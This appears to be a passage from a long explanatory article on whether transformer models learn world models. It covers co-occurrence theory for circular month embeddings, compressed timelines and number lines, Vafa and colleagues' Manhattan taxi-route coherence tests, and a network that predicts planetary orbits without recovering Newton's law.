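To find lists of numbers with these inner products, we use the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that is only scaled by a constant, called its eigenvalue, when we multiply the table by it. For example, multiplying the table by the pattern $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for the first row, $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the second, and $-0.8$ and $0$ for the other two. The result is the original pattern times 0.8, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8.

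| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | Nothing |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | Winter from summer |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 | Spring from autumn |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | Winter and summer from spring and autumn |

Researchers usually centre the embeddings before plotting them, by subtracting their average. This removes the first pattern, since it is the same for every season. To get each coordinate, we scale one of the remaining patterns to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8, the nonzero values become $\pm\sqrt{0.8/2} \approx \pm 0.63$. This puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), which are the corners of a square in calendar order.

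The two eigenvalues must be equal, because shifting every season by one place turns the winter–summer pattern into the spring–autumn one. If the eigenvalues differed, the square would be stretched into a diamond. The last pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the square into a saddle. Researchers have seen the same shape, which some call a Pringle, in language models' representations of the months.

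### Waves for months, years and places

With more points on the cycle, the patterns are sines and cosines. To see why, take the wave $\cos(kx)$ and the two words at distance $d$ on either side of position $x$. Their contribution when the table acts on the wave is

$$C(d)\,[\cos k(x+d) + \cos k(x-d)] = 2\,C(d)\cos(kd)\,\cos(kx).$$

The right-hand side is the original wave at $x$, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $x$. This holds at every distance, so the table only rescales the wave. The table rescales a sine wave of the same wavelength by the same factor, so the two waves form an equal pair. In the example, $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ are such a pair, a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year.

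If co-occurrence declines smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The two main coordinates of month number $m$ are then proportional to $\cos(30°m)$ and $\sin(30°m)$, so the twelve months lie on a circle.

In Wikipedia, the entries for both months and years decline roughly exponentially, as $C(\Delta x) = e^{-\Delta x/\sigma}$. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how slowly they decline, and positions run from −1 to 1. For a cycle, the function also has to add up the later and earlier repeats of each month. With many words on the cycle, the coordinates are $a_n\cos(k_nx)$ and $a_n\sin(k_nx)$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, up to a common scale factor, where

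$$k_n = \pi n, \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The circle dominates, and the faster waves add smaller ripples.

A timeline has two ends, so its waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The amplitude formula is the same, but the slowest wave satisfies $k_1 = \pi - \arctan(\sigma k_1)$. For $\sigma = 1$ this gives $k_1 \approx 2.03$, or about two-thirds of a cycle between the first year and the last. The first coordinate mostly rises along the timeline, while the second rises to the middle and falls again, so plotting them together makes a horseshoe. For places, the waves run in two directions, and the slowest waves vary gradually across the whole territory.

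The same calculation explains why linear probes work, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If we cut a cycle open and number the positions along it, the slowest sine wave accounts for $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variation in position, and the first three sine waves account for 83%. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ components, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/r$ on a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ on a map. We should therefore expect a high $R^2$ for dates or coordinates from any model that captures the main patterns in a table with this symmetry.

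### Checks on Wikipedia and larger models

Karkada and colleagues computed the table for the 25,000 most common words in the English Wikipedia, which had 2.7 billion words after cleaning. The entry for two months or two years depended mainly on the interval between them, and the embeddings followed the predicted curves. The formulas correctly predicted the waves' shapes and relative sizes, but usually not their overall scale, because the real table violates one of the simplifying assumptions.

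Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for months on a Wikipedia sample of only 17 million words. Using only the interval between two months, they predicted the entry for each pair with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The months' positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the names of the months reduced the average to 0.35.

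Karkada's group tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, by giving it prompts such as "In the year 1776" and plotting the activations at the last token. Months and years again lay on curves of the predicted shape. But the activations also contain patterns unrelated to time or place. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the American states, the researchers dropped the largest component because it reflected whether a state's name took two tokens, as New York does. The theory describes part of the geometry, and researchers have to know what they are looking for to separate that part from the rest.

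The word "May" shows how a language model can go beyond fixed word statistics. In the Wikipedia embeddings, it sits off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. It is also off the circle in Gemma when the prompt is the word alone. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. The network uses context to select the right sense, which no table of word pairs can do.

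### Erasing the links between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on text linking one month with another, as the explanation so far suggests. They set every table entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for chance, which is equivalent to deleting every sentence in which two months occur together. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original values of the erased entries.

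This works because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. "January" and "February" both often occur with words for snow and cold, so an embedding that puts each month near those words also puts the two months near each other. The circle depends on the lists being short. With 25,000 numbers per word, the embeddings could reproduce the table almost entry by entry, including the zeros, and the circle should disappear. With 1,000, the method has to keep the patterns that many words share and drop the exceptions.

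In a further test, the researchers used a table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no links between months. That was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words "one" to "seventeen" didn't help, since people don't use them more in one season than in another.

The researchers' model of this effect has a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each seasonal word has a peak at some time $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

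$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)],$$

where $g$ is largest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging their joint frequency over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

for some function $K$. The symmetry is now a consequence of the seasons and no longer a separate assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the months fill only 144 entries of the table. With enough seasonal words, erasing those entries makes hardly any difference.

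### A model of text and a model of the world

The circle of months summarises word use and also has a simple, checkable relation to the calendar. The theory describes the circle as a compressed table of word counts, which a sceptic can take as confirmation that language models merely summarise how people use words. But the hidden variable behind those counts is real. The tilt of the Earth's axis brings snow to the northern hemisphere in January, and people there write about snow in January. The two descriptions of the circle are therefore compatible, but they lead to different answers about whether a network has *learned* it in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a weighted sum could read the circle directly from a table of word counts.

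Word statistics also reflect the writers' point of view. Australians go to the beach in December, so a model trained only on Australian text should arrange the months in the same circle but put "beach" on the opposite side from where a model trained on English Wikipedia would put it.

Stars are a more extreme case, because two stars that look close together in the sky may be hundreds of light years apart. For *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich gave seven open-weight models the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in prompts such as "stargazers spot X right beside". In all but one model, linear probes recovered positions on the celestial sphere for objects left out of the fitting, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.65–0.85 and typical errors as low as 12–21 degrees. The probes found no consistent trace of the objects' distances from Earth,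 so the map they recovered is of the sky as seen from the ground. The models may still hold distances elsewhere, because the prompts concerned only that view.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues answered by extending the theory from shifts along a line to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. Word counts from only four old astronomy books partly recovered the positions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. In five of the seven language models, the activations also contained the more complex waves that the theory predicts for a sphere. The same mathematics applies to chords in Bach's chorales, whose co-occurrence hardly changes when every chord moves up or down by the same amount. The major and minor chords form interleaved circles, though no physical object has that shape. A circle in a network shows that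 the text has a symmetry, but people have to look outside the network to find what produced that symmetry.

The theory also leaves open whether a model uses the shapes that the theory explains. According to Berdnikov and Liokumovich, other researchers found that language models work out which day comes five days after Friday by rotating a circle of weekdays. The sky sphere seems to have no such clear role. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the weakest sphere of the models, but when asked for the objects' coordinates, it could place over 70% of them within one degree, so it must get those coordinates some other way.

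### What uneven coverage should do

Text covers some periods and places far more thoroughly than others. One might expect this to spread the well-covered parts out, but frequency alone has no such effect in the theory, because the table corrects for it. What matters is how quickly co-occurrence declines with distance. If the inner products match the table, the squared distance between two embeddings is

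$$2\,[C(0) - C(d)].$$

Suppose that entries for recent years decline exponentially over 10 years, because writers distinguish sharply between one recent year and the next, and that entries for remote years decline over 50. Two recent years a decade apart would then be 1.12 units apart, and two remote ones only 0.60, so recent history would take up more space per year than remote history. The proofs don't cover this case, since they assume a single rate of decline, but the prediction follows from the same reasoning.

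Karkada and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their Wikipedia timeline, which has kinks at the years of the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that those years don't relate to neighbouring years the way other years do.

Some distortion appears even when coverage is even. In simulated grids of places, the theory reproduces the centre but distorts the edges. The distance between embeddings is also limited. If entries decline over 50 years, points a century apart are 1.32 units apart, and points two centuries apart are only 1.40. Evidence of uneven coverage therefore has to show that the same gap in years produces a larger distance between embeddings in one part of the timeline than in another.

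### Warped timelines

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this in models' answers. They asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, about a million pairs per model, and compared the ratings with several measures of distance. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two years. Another was the difference between the logarithms of each year's distance from 2025. By this measure, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart ($\log 20 - \log 10$), but 1615 and 1625 are only 0.025 apart ($\log 410 - \log 400$), so the recent decade counts 28 times as much.

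As a control, the researchers asked the same question about the same figures but called them numbers instead of years. The table shows how well each measure predicted the ratings of four of the larger models, expressed as $R^2$.

| Model | Years: measured from 2025 | Years: plain logarithm | Numbers: measured from 2025 | Numbers: plain logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
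| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

For Llama and Qwen, changing one word in the question changed which measure fitted best. The digits can't explain that, so these models seem to treat years as points in time. But the result is less general than the paper's title suggests. Measuring from 2025 gave the best fit for only six of the 12 models, and for one of those six it predicted almost nothing. The researchers also chose 2025 themselves. When they instead estimated each model's reference year from its ratings, the values ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

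Future years bunched together even more than remote past years. Li and colleagues suggest that little text describes any particular future year, so 2310 and 2320 have much the same associations. They found similar bunching in three embedding models and took this as evidence that the distortion is already in the text. But those models are also trained networks, so the comparison can't show whether the bunching comes from the text or from how networks learn. Counting directly how often words occur together in the text, as Karkada's group did, would be a better test.

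*Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar emphasis on the present. Four models' similarity ratings peaked sharply at the present and declined gradually into the past and more steeply into the future. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve inside GPT-2 small in almost perfect order. That order doesn't show whether the years are evenly spaced.

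### Compressed number lines

Models also seem to compress numbers, even though numbers have no present moment. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured how far activations move at each step from one power of ten to the next. The ratio between the lengths of each step and the previous one is 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic one.

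They looked for the number line in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' true values. Partial least squares, like a linear probe, fits a direction to those values.

| Model | Step ratio without the true values | Step ratio when fitted to the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
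| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

The unsupervised method shows a number line at least roughly as compressed as a logarithmic scale, while the probe trained on true values partly or wholly straightens it. Such probes therefore tend to hide a warp in the representation, and this could also have happened with the dates and coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded. The unsupervised method can mislead too, because the direction of greatest variation may reflect something other than the numbers' size. In Llama-3.1-8B, that direction didn't put the numbers in order.

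Models also seem to represent durations on a compressed scale. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models scenarios with time spans from one day to 500 years. Along a direction that separates short spans from long ones, the activations moved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the span, with an average $R^2$ above 0.90 in every model.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) attributes the compression to how often each number appears in text. A system with limited capacity works best if it distinguishes common values more finely than rare ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number $n$ was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.77}$, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. Earlier work on perception predicts nearly logarithmic spacing for such a distribution, and Cacioli found this spacing in models from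 the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The evidence is correlational because nobody varied the frequencies. Cacioli's explanation also differs from Karkada's theory, in which frequency cancels out and only the pattern of co-occurrence matters. Researchers could compare the two explanations by training networks on texts in which some numbers are more common but their pattern of co-occurrence is unchanged.

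Cacioli also tested whether the models use the compressed line to decide which of two quantities is larger. In an early layer of Llama-3-8B, where the line was still indistinct, shifting activations along it changed the answers about four times as much as shifting them in a random direction. In a late layer, where the line was clearest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. The model apparently doesn't rely on its clearest number line for comparisons, although it may use magnitude in that layer in a form that a shift along one direction can't affect.

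## A street map of Manhattan learned from taxi routes

A map shows how places connect as well as where they are. The coordinates that probes decode from Llama-2 don't include these connections, so they can't show whether a model's answers about different journeys fit a single map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this that uses only a model's outputs. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, then checked whether the networks' own directions could all describe the same streets.

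### Legal moves without a board

Researchers often test for a world model by measuring how frequently a network's most probable next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that a high score on this test can be weak evidence of a world model. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, as in Connect 4, but nobody wins and play continues until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full.

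Now consider a model that ignores the game so far and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

Every move is legal in those positions, so the model is right more than 99% of the time with no information about the board.

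The score is misleading because it tests only the next move, and two positions can allow the same next moves but differ later. For one pair of boards in the paper, any sequence that is legal on one board and illegal on the other has at least four moves, and some sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence will distinguish them, but that sequence may be long. A model that gave exactly the right set of next moves after every sequence would have recovered the rules completely, but a model that is right after nearly every sequence may not have.

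### Compression and distinction

Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same address. The same turns are open to both from there, so a model with one coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. Vafa and colleagues call this *compression*, because the model must reduce many histories to one state. They call the opposite requirement *distinction*. If the taxis are at different corners, some continuation is legal for only one of them, and the model should allow it only for that taxi.

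To make this precise, let a state $q$ be a current intersection together with a destination, and let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from it. Let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after a route $s$, meaning that it gives every turn in them a probability above 1%. If routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state, compression requires

$$L_m(s_1) = L_m(s_2).$$

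If they lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but become illegal from $q_2$ at their very last turn. Let $B_m$ be the corresponding set for the model. Distinction then has two scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

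Recall is the share of the real differences between the two places that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The model that ignores the board in the stacking game has a recall of 0 because it accepts the same moves in every position.

Nobody can check every continuation, so the researchers sampled 30 complete ones that the model accepted after one route and tried them after the other. The pair failed if the model gave any turn in them a probability below 1%. With continuations of 40 turns, each pair has 1,200 chances to fail, so a model that was inconsistent on one turn in 1,700, independently of the others, would fail about half the pairs. A low score therefore shows that a model isn't perfectly coherent, but it doesn't show that most of its directions conflict.

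### Three kinds of route

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a one-way link between neighbouring intersections. Each street has one of eight compass directions. Vafa and colleagues produced three collections of routes on this map:

- *Shortest paths* connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths* connect the same points after the researchers added random traffic delays to the streets, in 50 different versions (31 million routes).
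- *Random walks* take a random street at every intersection and don't use the taxi data at all (91 million routes).

Each training sequence listed the start, the destination, the turns and an end marker. The researchers trained separate networks from scratch on each collection. On trips outside the training data, 96 to 99% of the routes they produced were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

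| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three trained networks score about the same on the next-turn test, and all do well when a linear probe is used to read the current intersection. Their compression scores differ widely, and even the best network fails the compression test for half the states. That network scored 1.00 on compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

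The random-walk network had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network and many more routes to learn from. But the noisy-path network was as large as the random-walk network and received more training in total, because it went through its routes five times. The variety of the routes therefore explains the gap better than network size or length of training.

The distinction scores of the two shortest-path networks are harder to interpret. Training on efficient routes doesn't reward a network for giving a legal but wasteful turn a probability above 1%, and the recall score counts a turn below that threshold as one the network treats as illegal. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised the shortest-path network's recall only from 0.18 to 0.29, though its probabilities for wasteful turns may be even lower. This problem affects compression less, because compression compares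 two routes after which the best way onward is the same. The lower threshold raised the random-walk network's compression to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it now accepted almost any turn. No threshold gave any of the networks good scores on all three measures.

### Streets that cannot exist

To show what the inconsistencies look like, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of places. Their program kept the real intersections and drew a real street for every legal turn. If a route went north from an intersection with no street to the north, for example, the program added a street to whichever intersection within a set distance let it follow the remaining directions furthest.

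Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map doesn't look much like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west run east, and others pass over several blocks like flyovers.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the program forces a fixed map onto directions that may not come from one. It also never requires a street labelled north-west to lead north-west, so the method itself allows some of the impossible streets. As a control, the researchers changed a random direction in 20% of a set of valid routes, matching the share of invalid routes from the random-walk network. The same program turned these routes into a map that looked much more like the real one.

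The network's routes and the control routes are equally accurate by this measure but have very different structure. A correct map with occasional random errors would have produced the tidier picture, so the program or the error rate alone can't explain the tangle. The network's errors must follow a different pattern from the random ones in the control.

Even a network with a perfect map could produce that pattern if it lost track of its location. When someone changes one direction in a correct route, the remaining directions still fit the streets, and the program adds one short link. But if a network continues a route as though it were at another intersection, the remaining directions fit that intersection instead, and the program may add a long link to reach it.

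### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks could recover from a forced change of route. At each turn, a program had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Training routes and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
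| Shortest paths, random detours | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random detours | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random detours | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks, least probable legal turn | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns. If a detour is forced at 1% of turns, about 32% of these routes should include at least one ($1 - 0.99^{38}$). At that rate, 31% of the network's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

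In the 1% condition, the program overrode 1% of the turns and closed no streets, but in MIT's news article about the research, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes it as closing 1% of the streets. The random-walk network performed well even when the program overrode half its turns, so the article's statement that detours made all the navigation models fail is too strong.

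The shortest-path networks evidently don't have a map that they can use to plan a new route after a detour, as a person with a street map could. Their training routes never included a taxi that had left its shortest path, so the detour test can't show whether they fail because they have no map or because they never learned to recover.

### Othello games and seating puzzles

The same tests gave very different results for two networks that Kenneth Li's group had trained on Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction precision and distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. When a program replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship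 network's games.

The near-perfect scores show that a network can pass these tests after learning only to predict the next move. Vafa suggests that random play helps because it includes bad moves that champions would avoid, though the collection of championship games was also far smaller.

Results from such specialised networks may not carry over to general language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. In these puzzles, a state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. The clues "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one arrangement. The clues "C is in seat 3" and "A is two seats away from C" leave the same one, so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair.

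| Model | Solves complete puzzles | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but passed the compression test only 21% of the time, and the best-scoring model, Qwen, passed 53% of the time. The test is strict, since a model failed if its verdict differed on any of five statements. If the statements were independent, GPT-4's score would correspond to agreement on about 73% of them, which is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. These models are now old, and their scores are little evidence about current ones, but the results show that a model can solve a task perfectly and still be incoherent on closely related questions.

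### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of Vafa's random-walk network to find out whether it had learned an inaccurate map or had learned an accurate one but lost track of its position. They computed a characteristic pattern for each intersection by averaging the activations from training routes that had reached it and subtracting the average over all positions. By matching activations from new routes to the closest pattern, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

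They then tested whether the network used these patterns. They gave it a route that stopped one turn short of its destination and replaced the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for another, from which a different turn led to the same destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network chose the right turn for the new intersection 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they added the pattern for a random intersection, and never without an edit.

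The network also represents the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's activation pattern and supplied a turn, the correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 77% of the 8,934 streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93%. Another set of activations indicates the direction of the destination. Without these activations, the network still made legal turns over 99% of the time, but it reached distant destinations in 23% of cases instead of 94%.

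A network with such a good map can still produce the tangle because its patterns for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the pattern for the true position is weak, a similar pattern can become stronger than it, and the network can then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one. Many such mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

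The true pattern becomes especially weak when a taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in the training routes are like this. For the map, Vafa's group used routes between random pairs of places, where the share is 5.4%. More than half of the illegal turns occurred at such positions.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations after both routes encoded the correct shared intersection. The failures therefore came from later errors in continuing the routes, not from representing one place as two. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the network still encoded the correct position at the start in 99.8% of cases.

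Beckmann and colleagues also reduced the errors by strengthening the correct pattern after every turn, which removed about two-thirds of the illegal routes between random places. But compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and detour success only from 63% to 72%. Either strengthening the pattern at one layer doesn't fully correct the mistaken positions, or mistaken positions are only part of the explanation.

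The two networks trained on shortest paths lack a good map. The same method identified only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other with at least 90% accuracy. Probes for where each street leads were right 24% and 12% of the time, respectively, compared with 89% for the random-walk network. Vafa's location probes had scored over 0.90 on both networks, but those scores average over positions in test routes, so a limited number of busy intersections may account for much of them. Both networks represent the direction of the destination, which may help explain how they find good routes without a good map.

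### Training to look further ahead

Low compression might result from training the network to predict only the next token. With *multi-token prediction*, a network also learns to predict several later tokens, so two routes that continue the same way share more of their training targets. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this on the shortest-path collection in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. Predicting four or eight tokens raised compression from 0.108 to at most 0.119, an increase within the margin of error. When they also trained the network to predict its own later activations, compression rose to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 0.69 to 0.73.

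Zhong and colleagues also found a drawback to the method. In smaller artificial street networks, predicting four tokens made illegal shortcuts towards a likely future position about six times as probable. The probability was still only 0.013%, but a single illegal turn makes a route invalid.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the random-walk collection. Its method trains a network to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next turn. The resulting network scored 0.71 on compression, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training and 0.64 for multi-token prediction. These scores aren't comparable with the original 0.50 because the tests covered only destinations within 50 turns.

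Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of the same design on a common scale. The original random-walk network scored 0.52. Of the newer networks, the one with ordinary training also scored 0.52, and the one trained on next-state prediction scored 0.56. Ordinary training led to a third as many confused intersections as in the original, and next-state prediction to a sixth as many. But both newer networks identified almost exactly the same share of intersections as the original, so most of the improvement seems to come from tracking position more reliably on a map that was already good.

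## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

The Manhattan tests evaluated networks on the task they were trained for, but a model of the world should also help with other tasks. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws give much the same orbits, but they also apply to pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. In a thread on X, Vafa (2025) used this history to distinguish prediction, which concerns one task, from a world model, which carries over to many. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this distinction into a test and applied it to a network that predicts orbits.

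### What a network assumes from a few examples

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does better on unseen cases than any other when averaged over every possible rule. Each method can therefore learn only some rules well, and its inductive bias determines which ones. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network with a world model should favour rules that depend only on the state of that world. They test for this preference with what they call an *inductive bias probe*.

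Their simplest test world is a row of up to five positions. A counter starts at position 1, and each step moves it left or right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. After a network has learned to predict the next step, the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tune a copy of the network (train it briefly on a new task) using 100 labelled sequences, then have it label new ones. They repeat this with 100 random labellings.

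In larger worlds, many states never occur among the 100 examples. Either label is then allowed, so the researchers can't score accuracy. They check instead whether a copy gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and whether it tends to give different labels to sequences that end in different states. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label from the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The scores for respecting and distinguishing states are

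$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

Suppose the copies give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label in 80 of the 100 labellings, and give "right" and "right, right" different labels in 30. The raw scores are 0.80 and 0.30. A perfect learner would get 1 and 0.50, because two different positions receive different random labels only half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so both would become 0.60. Both scores are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would always give matching positions the same label but would never distinguish different ones.

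The scores resemble the compression and distinction measures in the taxi study, but they measure what a network learns next. They don't depend on whether researchers label Othello discs by colour or by owner, unlike the results of the first linear probes on the game.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a network could process it as a token. A network with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position.

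The network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A planet often moves very little between observations, so a high $R^2$ is easy to get. Based on the errors in the paper, repeating the previous position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average. But for predictions one step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from this method, and for predictions 100 steps ahead it was roughly 1,000 times smaller.

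In Newton's mechanics, the state of such a system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on simple functions of this state, using 100 examples for each. They compared the copies' predictions with those of a program that received the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

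The researchers next fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. With the correct force at 1% of the points on the solar system's orbits, the network predicted the rest poorly. After further fine-tuning on about 9,000 simulated systems, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. In another it was proportional to $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$.

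To check that the formula search works, the researchers also ran it on predictions from a simple control method, which received the true state and predicted forces from the two most similar labelled cases. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This goes beyond the evidence, because the samples were random sets of 1,000 points from the same test data, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions had followed a simple law, each search should have found it. The searches found five unrelated formulas, which shows that no simple law fits but not that the network switches between five laws.

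The control also had an advantage, since it received the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could hardly have inferred it from positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, because it is easier to infer both masses from their movements. That network's formula was wrong too, with a force that declined exponentially with distance.

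### Boards with the same legal moves

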